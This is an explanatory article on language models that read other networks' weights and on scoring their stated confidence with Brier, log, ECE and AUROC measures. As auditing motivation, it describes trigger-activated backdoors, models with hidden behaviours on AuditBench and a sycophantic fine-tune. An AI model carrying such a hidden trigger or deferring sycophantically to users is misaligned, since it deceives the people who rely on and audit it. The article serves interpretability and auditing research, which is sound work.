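# Calibrated confidence from models that read neural network weights: eliciting, scoring and interpreting it

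## How a model reads weights, and what its confidence is about

A weight-reading model, or reader, takes the parameters of another neural network, the target network, as input and describes in words what that network does or has learned. Most other methods for studying a network require running it on chosen inputs and examining its replies or internal activity, so they can miss behaviour that those inputs don't produce. For example, a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, and it can go unnoticed in any number of ordinary tests. Reading the weights avoids this problem in principle, because whatever the network learned is stored in them. Most readers that answer in plain language date from 2025 and 2026, and they make many mistakes, so it is natural to want a probability for each claim.

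In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the language model Qwen3-8B to mention the NBA, the American basketball league, in its answers, but only when the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and more digits. When the code 432123 came before a question about whether language models are smart, the model compared them to star basketball players. With the code 123456, it answered as an ordinary assistant would. Suppose a reader model receives only the weights that this training changed and returns a record with three fields. The claims and percentages below are invented, but the last column follows from how Goel and colleagues built the network.

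| Field | Reader's claim | Stated confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Works a favourite topic into unrelated answers | 85% | True |
| Domain | Professional basketball | 70% | True |
| Trigger | The user mentions a sport | 40% | False: a numeric code opens the message |

Each row is a claim, a statement with a rule for deciding whether it is true. The percentages are stated confidence, meaning the reader wrote them itself. An auditor with reason to trust these numbers would treat the behaviour as probable and search for its trigger.

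### Weights, updates and adapters

A network's weights are the numbers it uses, mostly by multiplication, to turn an input into an output. They are arranged in matrices, with several in each layer. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The weight update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update has as many numbers as the model has weights.

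LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes the update much smaller. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, A and B, whose product BA is the change. A full update to a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million entries. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has only 65,536, and it can change what the matrix does along only 16 directions. Adapters take little compute to train, so it is practical to make the thousands of fine-tuned networks with known contents that are needed to train a reader.

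### General-purpose models given weights as text

The simplest way to build a reader is to paste the weights into a chatbot's prompt. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described doing roughly this with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, in a blog post published on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model had no special training for the task. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Takehi's team printed one row of numbers for each input unit, listing its connections to every unit in the next layer, and then asked in ordinary English what the network did.

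Astra named the game that each of four small networks played (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without a list of candidates. It also named the shape that each of three image generators drew, though it sketched outlines where the generators produce filled shapes. It identified the training language (Python, English or romanised Japanese) of three small language models that predict text one character at a time, using only the middle layers, in both attempts at each. When it had to tell from the weights which of two fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic, it got 0 of 4 attempts right. It picked the right one in all three pairs once the researchers let it look at attention patterns, which show what parts of a text the model draws on as it runs.

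The post covers writing and editing weights as well as reading them, which is why it uses the word "programming". Astra wrote a network from scratch that scored 517 at Breakout, compared with 25 for a conventionally trained network of the same design. It also raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher outside the project, thinks these abilities probably emerged only because Astra had trained on earlier human-led experiments of the same kind.

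It is harder to tell how much of the reading came from the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, notes that the prompt for the game networks labelled each input channel as the agent, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. The inputs form a ten-by-ten grid, so every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, plotted the sizes of those weights as a heatmap in which a person can see the Breakout paddle along the bottom row. A correct answer of "Breakout" could therefore rest on a picture in the first-layer weights and general knowledge of old video games, with little understanding of what the later layers compute. Takehi and colleagues ran most of their probes between one and four times and did not state grading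 rules, and only later replications, some of them with Anthropic's Claude, began to distinguish these possibilities.

Writing weights as text also takes many tokens (the chunks in which language models process text). Kundu measured a network of 13,586 weights at about 63,000 tokens when printed to three decimals, and about 36,000 when printed as integers. At the integer rate, a full update to the single 2,048-by-2,048 matrix from before would take about 11 million tokens.

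### Readers trained for the job

The alternative is to train a language model to accept weights as a separate kind of input instead of as text. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) does this for very small target networks, with Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters, as the reader. The method splits each weight matrix into rows and uses a learned linear layer to map each row to a vector of 2,048 numbers, the width of the reader's internal vectors. It then adds a tag for the matrix the row came from. The reader receives the resulting sequence along with a question.

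Kabra and colleagues first trained the reader to predict a small network's output on a given input. Its accuracy on one block of the network stayed at 45% because it had learned to answer without using the block's weights. The block adds its result to a copy of its input, and a classifier given only that input scored 45.1%. To fix this, the researchers split the computation into five passes through the reader, with ordinary code handling the steps in between. Accuracy then rose to 99% on networks that weren't in the reader's training data.

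For auditing, they replaced simulation with questions about a network's properties. They generated about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless flaw, none with a backdoor, and trained the reader on 17 types of question, such as whether a network has dead neurons. The answers were short and came from a fixed vocabulary. At test time, they asked the reader 13 questions about each new network and combined the answers into one anomaly score, which separated backdoored networks from clean ones well above chance. The score ranks networks by how suspicious they look, but it is not the probability that a network has a backdoor. The target networks had only about 2,000 parameters each.

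LoRAcles work at a more realistic scale, on adapters for models with billions of parameters. The steps below follow the model card *LoRAcle*, which documents a reader built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a 48-layer model.

1. The input is a LoRA adapter for that same model, with matrices A and B for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in every layer: four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part.

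2. A singular value decomposition rewrites each product BA as a sum of simple terms, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , in order of strength. Each term amounts to a rule: when the matrix's input points along v, add something along u, in proportion to σ.

3. From each of the 16 strongest terms the procedure keeps one direction. A transformer's layers all read from and write to a shared running vector, the residual stream, here 2,048 numbers long. For matrices that read from the stream the procedure keeps v, and for matrices that write to it, u. Sixteen terms, 48 layers and seven kinds of matrix give 5,376 vectors, which the card calls direction tokens.

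4. The reader's prompt contains 5,376 placeholder question marks under headings for the strongest term, the next strongest and so on. At the output of decoder layer 1, near the bottom of the reader, a small piece of code adds one direction token to the internal vector at each placeholder. If h is the vector already there and v̂ is the direction token scaled to length one, the new vector is h + ‖h‖v̂, so the addition is as long as the original.

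5. A question in ordinary text follows the placeholders, the remaining layers process everything together, and the reader writes its answer word by word.

In this model, the feed-forward matrices come in 128 parallel copies, called experts. The extraction procedure pools the experts' directions, because averaging the experts first makes their changes cancel and weakens the signal about a hundredfold.

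The formula in step 4 uses vectors of length one, so it discards the strengths σ, and the headings keep only their order. Multiplying an entire adapter by ten therefore leaves the reader's input unchanged. The reader has no direct way to tell whether a fine-tune changed the model a lot or hardly at all, which a person judging how sure to be about the fine-tune would probably want to know.

The training data needs no human labels. The developers fine-tuned about 13,400 adapters for 16 steps each on small sets of documents, then trained the reader to answer questions about those documents from the direction tokens alone. A typical question in the *LoRAcles* data is "Briefly: what was the given model trained to know or do?", and its answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. On 181 adapters kept out of training, the reader predicted the correct answers much better from an adapter's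 own tokens than from another adapter's, so the tokens carry some information about the documents. According to the card, though, the reader can attach the wrong name to the right event.

The paper *LoRAcles* extends the recipe to as many as 100,000 adapters and to targets as large as Llama-3.3-70B. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours built in. It also warns that LoRAcles are prone to hallucinations and currently bring out only the most salient changes in behaviour, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. A good reader could in principle give a hallucinated claim a low probability, but a change it never mentions gets no probability at all. A record can therefore have well-calibrated confidence for every claim it lists and still omit the behaviour that mattered.

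### Adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe itself

Goel and colleagues, whose basketball model opened this section, use a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. It trains one LoRA adapter instead of a separate reader. Adding the adapter to a fine-tuned model makes that model answer questions about its own fine-tuning.

The original model is M, the weight update is δ, and the trained adapter is A_M (a whole adapter, unlike the matrix A above). The fine-tuned model is M + δ, and the model that answers is M + δ + A_M. To train the adapter, Goel and colleagues made thousands of updates whose contents they knew. They attached the same A_M to each resulting model and adjusted it until the models gave the right descriptions. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, M + A_M + δ is the same network, and we can think of M + A_M as a reader that takes in an update by having it added to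 its weights, so the update doesn't need to be converted into tokens. The design is a bet that a model already uses its weights to produce text and may need only a small adjustment to describe some of what they contain.

The main test used 4,760 models like the basketball one, each with its own favourite topic and three-digit trigger, and held back 100 of them. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", and another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. The average score was 4.76 with the adapter attached and 1.21 without it. Inferring the topic from the fine-tuned models' replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible zero-width space, scoring 4.66 when the space opened the message and 4.58 when it was at a random position. In a second test, each model had been trained on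 100 stories written around one unseen headline, and the task was to recover the headline.

These results are strong, but each adapter learned to answer only one fixed question. In the main test that question was about the topic, so the trigger row of the record above would have stayed empty. The method also needs a known base model to measure the update from. Kabra and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, a Weight Oracle, which reads a network's absolute weights from outside, with no earlier version to compare against.

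### Calibration and discrimination

The training described so far teaches a reader to produce the right words. The reader must also give good probabilities, and it can fail at this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose three readers see the same ten claims, six true and four false, and each gives a confidence for every claim.

| Reader | On the six true claims | On the four false claims | Calibrated? | AUROC |
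|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | Yes | 0.71 |
| Flat | 60% on all | 60% on all | Yes | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 99% on all | 90% on all | No | 1.00 |

A reader is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the claims are true, so about 80% of the claims it gives 80% should be true. Both readers are calibrated on these ten claims. The graded reader gave 80% to five claims, of which four are true, and 40% to the other five, of which two are true. The flat reader gave 60% to all ten, of which six are true.

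Discrimination is how well the confidence numbers separate true claims from false ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are overall. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Six true and four false claims make 24 true-false pairs. The graded reader gives the true claim more confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and less in 2, so its AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. The flat reader ties every time and gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. Its 60% matches the share of claims that are true but doesn't help anyone decide which claim to check first.

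The inflated reader ranks every true claim above every false one, but its confidence averages 95% when only 60% of its claims are true. This fault is easier to correct than the flat reader's, because an auditor with enough graded examples can learn that 90% from the inflated reader means "probably wrong" and adjust. Adjustment can't separate the flat reader's true claims from its false ones, because it gives them all 60%. The anomaly score from Weight Oracles is a real example of discrimination without calibration. It sorts networks usefully but doesn't give the probability that any of them has a backdoor.

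Ten claims can illustrate the definitions, but they are far too few to test a reader's calibration. Even if a perfectly calibrated reader gives 80% confidence to each of five independent claims, exactly four will be true only about 41% of the time.

### Whose confidence, and about what

Target networks often produce probabilities too, but these are about individual inputs, whereas a reader's confidence is about the network itself. A target might give 97% to "water" for one image, while a reader might give 97% to "this network classifies animals". The target's own accuracy and certainty don't carry over to the reader's claim. For example, Ahmed trained a small network to sort satellite images into six types of land cover, and it got 99.57% of the test images right. Claude Opus 5.5, given the weights as text, took it for a classifier of animal photographs trained on CIFAR-10, a popular collection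 of small pictures. In a revised prompt, Ahmed asks for separate confidence in the type of image and in the meaning of each output, since a reader may have good evidence for one and almost none for the other.

Claims about frequency can cause similar confusion. A reader might be 90% confident that "the model inserts a malicious link in about a third of its replies". The third is how often the target inserts the link, while the 90% is how strongly the reader's evidence supports the whole claim.

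In Diff Interpretation Tuning, the reader is less clearly separate from the model being read, because the fine-tuned network describes its own changes. If fine-tuning made a model more assertive in general, it could plausibly also make the model more assertive about its fine-tuning, and a stated 90% would then partly reflect the fine-tuning under audit. A separate reader is less exposed to this problem, although an unusual update might still distort its confidence.

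Bad readings mostly don't look bad, because a language model writes fluent, specific prose whether or not its input contains usable evidence. The LoRAcle developers have run into this more than once. The model card *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* describes a setting in which the injected directions were too weak for the model receiving them, so it made practically no difference which network's tokens went in. An early version on the card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* never learned to read its direction tokens and scored 0% on AuditBench, where the corrected version peaked at 48.2%. A reader that can't use its input can still describe a fine-tune, but only from its general sense of what fine-tunes tend to be about.

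Goworek and colleagues found much the same behavior in a general-purpose model, and also recorded its confidence. They shuffled the weights of game-playing networks within each matrix, which destroys the layout that identifies the game, and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, what the networks played. It answered "Pac-Man" in 7 of 8 cases, and its median confidence was 80%. Someone who saw only one of those answers would have had no reason to doubt that it came from the weights, and the high confidence would have made it more misleading.

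## Scoring a single stated probability

A single stated probability is hard to call right or wrong, because 80% can be a reasonable probability for a claim that turns out to be false. To judge a reader, a researcher therefore collects many claims whose truth is already known and uses a rule to score each probability against the outcome. Some natural rules give the best score to a reader that exaggerates its confidence. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed that forecasters state probabilities and that the bureau score them by squared error.

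Let r be the probability a reader reports for a claim, and let x be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is (r − x)², averaged over claims, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. In the invented record for the basketball model, the reader gave 85% to a true claim about behaviour, which scores 0.15² = 0.0225, and 40% to a false claim about the trigger, which scores 0.4² = 0.16. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for every outcome, such as both "rain" and "no rain". For yes-or-no questions, this doubles the score, giving a range from 0 to 2.

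The other common rule, the log score, is −ln r for a true claim and −ln(1 − r) for a false one. The same two claims score 0.16 and 0.51. Lower is better for both rules.

### Why the honest probability scores best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the probability they actually hold. The rule is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse. (Giving everybody a zero would be proper, but not strictly.)

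Suppose that, on a reader's evidence, a claim has probability p of being true. If the reader reports r, its Brier score is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which comes entirely from the uncertainty about the claim. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25, and reporting 1 adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.30.

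The expected log score is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is negative when r is below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at r = p.

Unlike squared error, absolute error, |r − x|, isn't proper. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, or p + (1 − 2p)r, which is a straight line in r. When p is above one half, the line slopes downwards, so the expected error is lowest at r = 1. The table shows all three rules for a claim with a true probability of 70%.

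| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A reader minimizes its expected absolute error by reporting 100% for a claim that has only a 51% chance of being true. A researcher who chose the reader with the lowest absolute error would therefore tend to get one that rounds every probability to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery give the same warning about the linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no claim, the linear score equals one minus the absolute error.

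*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has language models play a game in which they win or lose points according to their confidence. The game uses a version of the log score, which is strictly proper. But the paper incorrectly states that a rule with equal gains and losses at each confidence level would also be strictly proper. If a right answer at confidence r earns f(r) points and a wrong one loses f(r), the expected gain is (2p − 1)f(r), where p is the probability that the answer is right. When p is above 1/2, the best report is the confidence with the largest f(r), regardless of p's exact value.

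The derivations don't require a language model to hold a probability in the sense that a weather forecaster does, which is debatable. If 70% of the claims a reader makes on a certain kind of evidence are true, writing 70% for all of them gives a better average score than any other single number. Scoring a reader with a proper rule doesn't by itself make the reader honest. Someone has to adjust the reader to improve its score, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) did by adding the Brier score to a training reward.

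### One construction for every proper rule

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described a construction that covers proper scoring rules in general. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains it with a drawing that treats scores as rewards. The explanation below turns that drawing upside down because the Brier score is a penalty.

An honest forecaster who reports probability p expects a squared-error penalty of p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this penalty forms a dome with height 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The tangent to the dome at a reported probability r gives the penalty for each outcome. Its height at p = 1 is the penalty if the claim is true, and its height at p = 0 is the penalty if the claim is false. At r = 0.9, the dome has height 0.09 and slope −0.8, so the tangent has height 0.01 at p = 1 and 0.81 at p = 0, which match the squared errors (1 − 0.9)² and 0.9².

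If a forecaster holds 70% but reports 90%, the expected penalty is the height of that same tangent above 0.7, which is 0.25, as in the table. The dome is only 0.21 high there. Since a dome lies below all of its tangents and meets each at just one point, the lowest tangent above 0.7 is the one that touches the dome at 0.7. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, and the same argument works for any strictly dome-shaped curve. The entropy curve, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the log score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), each smooth curve corresponds to exactly one rule.

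Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, so choosing among them requires a further criterion. For models that read weights, that criterion will usually be how heavily to penalize a confident mistake.

### Confident errors and the cap on the log score

The Brier and log scores nearly agree on claims made with moderate confidence but diverge when a reader is almost certain and wrong.

| Stated confidence | Brier if true | Brier if false | Log if true | Log if false |
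|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier penalty for a false claim hardly changes between 99% and 99.9% stated confidence, but the log penalty rises by 2.3 each time the reader divides its stated chance of error by ten. One argument for the log penalty's increase is that an auditor who acts on 99.9% may skip every further check, so a reader that states 99.9% should be wrong a tenth as often as one that states 99%.

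Under the log score, one false claim made with 100% confidence gives the reader an infinite average penalty, however good its other claims were. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) notes that Savage deliberately left the log score out of his theory because of these infinite values. Language models readily write "100%", so anyone who applies the log score to them has to cap the confidence below 1.

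Fang and colleagues cap confidence at 99%. In their game, which has four possible answers, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore gains five points if the answer is right and loses another 100 if it is wrong, so it is worth doing only when the answer is more than about 95% likely to be right.

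The cap can determine the log score, though. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied language models that describe another model's activations (not its weights) and asked them to name a secret word that the other model had learned. The one built on Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as "100" almost every time and was right in 21.7% of cases. Its Brier score was 0.783, the share of wrong answers. Its log score was 18.02, or about 23 for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for giving the truth a probability of one in ten billion. Without a cap, the log score would have been infinite, so the software seems to have capped the confidence just short of 1. With a cap of 99%, the same answers would have scored 3.6. Log scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same cap, at least when the readers sometimes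 claim certainty.

The Brier and log scores also differ in how they weight decision thresholds. An auditor might investigate every claim whose stated probability is above some threshold, such as 5% for a backdoor in a medical system or 80% for a harmless quirk. We can score a reader separately on the decisions each threshold would produce. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), averaging these scores over all thresholds with equal weight gives the Brier score, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

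Because the two rules weight errors differently, they can rank readers differently. Suppose two readers each make the same ten claims, nine of them true, and one states 99% every time while the other states 70%. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), and the second has the better log score (0.44 against 0.47). Neither is calibrated, and which error is worse depends on how the auditor will use the numbers. Where readers state round numbers like 100%, the Brier score seems the safer main score because it needs no cap. The log score is worth reporting beside it when rare confident mistakes would do serious harm.

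### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A single score doesn't show what a reader is doing wrong. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier reported, it rained after 7% of the forecasts below 20% and after only half of those at 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier added that forecasts need more than a good match with observed frequencies to be useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster gives probabilities away from the middle of the scale.

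The Brier score contains both considerations, and the identity used earlier separates them. Put all claims with the same stated confidence into one group. Let group k hold a share wₖ of the claims, with confidence fₖ and a fraction oₖ of them true. Within the group the average squared error is (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), by the same algebra as before. If o is the fraction of all claims that are true, summing over the groups and rearranging gives

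Brier score = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if each group's confidence equals the fraction of its claims that are true. The second sum is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' fractions are from the overall fraction of true claims. Higher resolution lowers the score. The last term is the outcome uncertainty, which depends only on the claims and is largest when half of them are true.

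The graded, flat and inflated readers of the ten-claim example, where six claims were true, come out as follows.

| Reader | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded (80% or 40%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Flat (always 60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Inflated (99% or 90%) | 0.324 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.324 |

The inflated reader has the worst score despite its perfect ranking, and all of that score is calibration error. Adjusting its stated probabilities could therefore bring its score down to zero, while the other two readers have no calibration error to remove.

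*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that such a split exists for proper scores in general, and that a better-informed forecaster has the advantage in the resolution term. This matters a good deal for readers of weights. A reader can remove its calibration error without looking at any weights, by learning how often claims like its own tend to be true. Whatever it learns from a particular network can only show up as resolution. (The reverse doesn't hold, since a reader may also gain resolution by knowing that claims about topics are usually right and claims about triggers usually wrong.)

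### What ECE and AUROC leave out

Machine-learning papers more often report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and calculates the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

Binning makes the measure easy to plot, but the result depends on where the bin edges are. The inflated reader has an ECE of 0.37 if its claims at 90% and 99% fall in different bins and 0.35 if they share one. Errors inside a bin can also cancel. If a reader assigns 81% to claims that are true 89% of the time, and 89% to an equal number of claims that are true 81% of the time, the bin from 80% to 90% shows no gap.

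More seriously, ECE doesn't measure discrimination. Torrielli and colleagues point out that a method can earn a low ECE by always giving the same number, as long as that number is close to the overall accuracy, so they also report AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration, and halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. It is also undefined when all the claims are true or all are false, because there are no pairs of true and false claims to compare.

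Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat the MIT group's weight-reading experiments, and in one test good average calibration turned out to be useless. Like the MIT group, Kundu used three small language models trained on Python, romanised Japanese and English, and gave Claude only the middle layers. The parts that tie the network to characters were missing, so nothing in the file showed which character was which. Claude could compute anything from the weights but could not run the network, and it had no list of languages to choose from.

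In five attempts at each model, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, with confidence between 30% and 40%. Five of the 15 answers were right. Average confidence and accuracy were both about a third, so by that standard the calibration was excellent. But the confidence values didn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Setting every confidence to 35% gives a Brier score of 0.2225, while someone who had never seen the weights and always gave a confidence of one third would have scored 0.2222.

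The match between confidence and accuracy was also partly a coincidence of the design. A third of the answers were right because a third of the networks were English. If only one network in ten had been English, the same answers at the same confidence would have been right 10% of the time, and Claude would have looked badly overconfident.

The weights contained evidence that set the Python model apart. Claude estimated that this network used about 75 to 100 distinct directions for its characters, against 26 to 38 for the other two. But it interpreted every estimate as a sign of English, so the evidence changed neither its answer nor its confidence. In the Python case it argued that the count fell off too gradually for source code, and it never considered romanised Japanese.

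### Why six correct answers can't establish calibration

In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude's answers were all correct, which makes its confidence hard to judge for a different reason. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model. It tried each pair twice from the weights alone and twice more with a tool that displayed attention patterns on texts it chose.

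| Evidence | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 75%, 75% | 6 of 6 | 0.081 |
| With attention tool | 88%, 90% | 85%, 87% | 85%, 85% | 6 of 6 | 0.018 |

From weights alone, four answers at 70% each contribute a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, and two at 75% each contribute 0.25² = 0.0625. The six squared errors add up to 0.485, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.081. With the tool, the squared errors add up to 0.1088, and the score is 0.018.

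These scores don't show that the tool made Claude's confidence better calibrated, because every answer in both sets was right. A reader that wrote 100% every time would have scored a perfect 0 on either set. When every answer is right, outcome uncertainty and resolution are both zero, and the Brier score measures only how far the stated confidence fell below 100%. Any increase in confidence then improves the score, whether or not the evidence justifies the increase.

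Claude had a sensible reason not to be more confident. It had found that one model in each pair copied answer labels such as "A" or "3" much more strongly, which fits a sycophant, but it noted that an honest model also has to output a label. If 70% to 75% was the right level of confidence given that evidence, the Brier score would average about 0.20 over a long series of similar tests. The observed 0.081 could then be luck, or Claude could equally have been underconfident, and six answers are too few to tell which.

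The six answers also aren't independent. Kundu notes that the two attempts at each pair are correlated, because Claude named the same part of the network in both. Counting by pairs, Claude got three out of three. Random guessing would do that one time in eight, and a reader whose 70%, 70% and 75% were perfectly calibrated would do it 37% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that Claude can tell these models apart, but it provides very little evidence about whether 70% was the right number to write.

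### Sampling error

Even when claims are independent, it takes many of them to check calibration at a single confidence level. Among 100 such claims given 80%, the fraction true has a standard error of four percentage points. If the real rate were 70%, a standard significance test would detect the difference about two times in three.

ECE also has a problem in small tests, where even a perfectly calibrated reader scores above zero. For example, a reader might state confidences of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each exactly right in the long run. In a test of 100 claims, ten at each level, the fraction true at each level will differ by chance from the stated confidence by about ten percentage points on average. ECE ignores the direction of these misses, so they don't cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.10. With 1,000 claims it falls to about 0.03. A reader that writes 60% for everything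 and is right 60% of the time has an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 100 claims, because they all fall into a single bin. A small test therefore favours the reader whose confidence never varies, although the other one is far more useful.

To estimate how large an ECE chance alone would produce, the evaluator can keep the stated confidences, simulate outcomes with exactly those probabilities, compute the ECE, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the real ECE lies well inside the simulated range, the data show no sign of miscalibration. Chance differences between small groups also inflate the calibration and resolution terms of the Brier score, but they don't bias the overall score because it averages over individual claims without binning them.

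A large number of answers can also come from only a few networks. Torrielli and colleagues collected 6,000 answers for each method from 20 target models, each with 100 prompts and three versions of the question. The 300 answers about one secret word all depend on the same fine-tuned model, and accuracy varied tenfold between words. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would carry as much information about the average. It is N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) for N answers in clusters of m, where ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 6,000 answers are equivalent to 194 independent ones. If answers about the same word were always right or wrong together, they would be equivalent to 20.

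The remedy is to resample whole networks. The evaluator draws 20 times at random from the 20 target models, with repeats allowed, takes all 300 answers belonging to each model drawn, and recomputes the score. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the scores shows how much the score depends on which networks were in the test. Torrielli and colleagues checked their comparisons between confidence methods this way, then repeated the check while also resampling the prompts and the questions. The comparisons they checked came out the same way in at least 98% of the resamples. But their confidence intervals for individual scores resample single answers as if they were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow to show how much the scores would vary with new secret words.

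Resampling can't make up for testing very few networks. In Kundu's sycophancy experiment, accuracy was 100% on three pairs, so every resample would also show 100% and the resulting interval for accuracy would have no width. The estimate would look very precise only because the sample contains no failures to draw.

### Comparison with the base rate

A Brier score has to be compared with a baseline on the same claims, because outcomes are more uncertain in some sets of claims than in others. If 2% of networks have a backdoor, a reader that gives every network a 2% probability scores 0.0196 without reading any weights. If half of them have one, a reader that always gives 50% scores 0.25. A reader's score is evidence that the weights helped only if it beats this constant forecast.

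Brier already made this comparison. In a set of ten forecasts where it rained three times, the forecasters scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Nobody knows in advance that it will rain three times out of ten, but a forecaster who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. For weight readers too, the constant should come from networks outside the test set or from the test's design. In the sycophancy experiment, one model in each pair is sycophantic by design, so the constant is 50% and scores 0.25. Claude's scores of 0.081 and 0.018 are both well below this, whereas its language answers only matched the constant.

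A method can have a low ECE and still barely beat a constant forecast, so the comparison is still needed. On the Gemma-2-9B oracle, Torrielli and colleagues also computed confidence from the probability the oracle assigned to its answer. This had an ECE of 0.037, among the lowest in the study, and a Brier score of 0.162. The oracle was right 21.7% of the time, so giving 21.7% for every answer would have had a Brier score of 0.170. The method looked good almost entirely because its confidence was low on average and the oracle was usually wrong. On the larger Gemma-3-27B oracle, a method that scored each of 20 candidate words had an ECE of 0.131, more than three times as high. But its Brier score was 0.095, compared with 0.248 for a constant forecast equal to its accuracy.

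Researchers often express the comparison as a skill score, 1 − (reader's Brier score)/(constant's Brier score), which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that score the same as the constant and negative for worse ones. Skill scores are easy to interpret, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a test has only one claim, the constant forecast is 30%, and the reader's evidence makes the claim 70% likely. The constant's score is 0.49 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false, so dividing by it makes errors on a false claim count more than five times as much. The reader then gets the best expected skill by reporting 30%, even though the evidence supports 70%. This incentive to misreport fades with many independent claims, because the denominator hardly varies, but tests of weight readers tend to be small.

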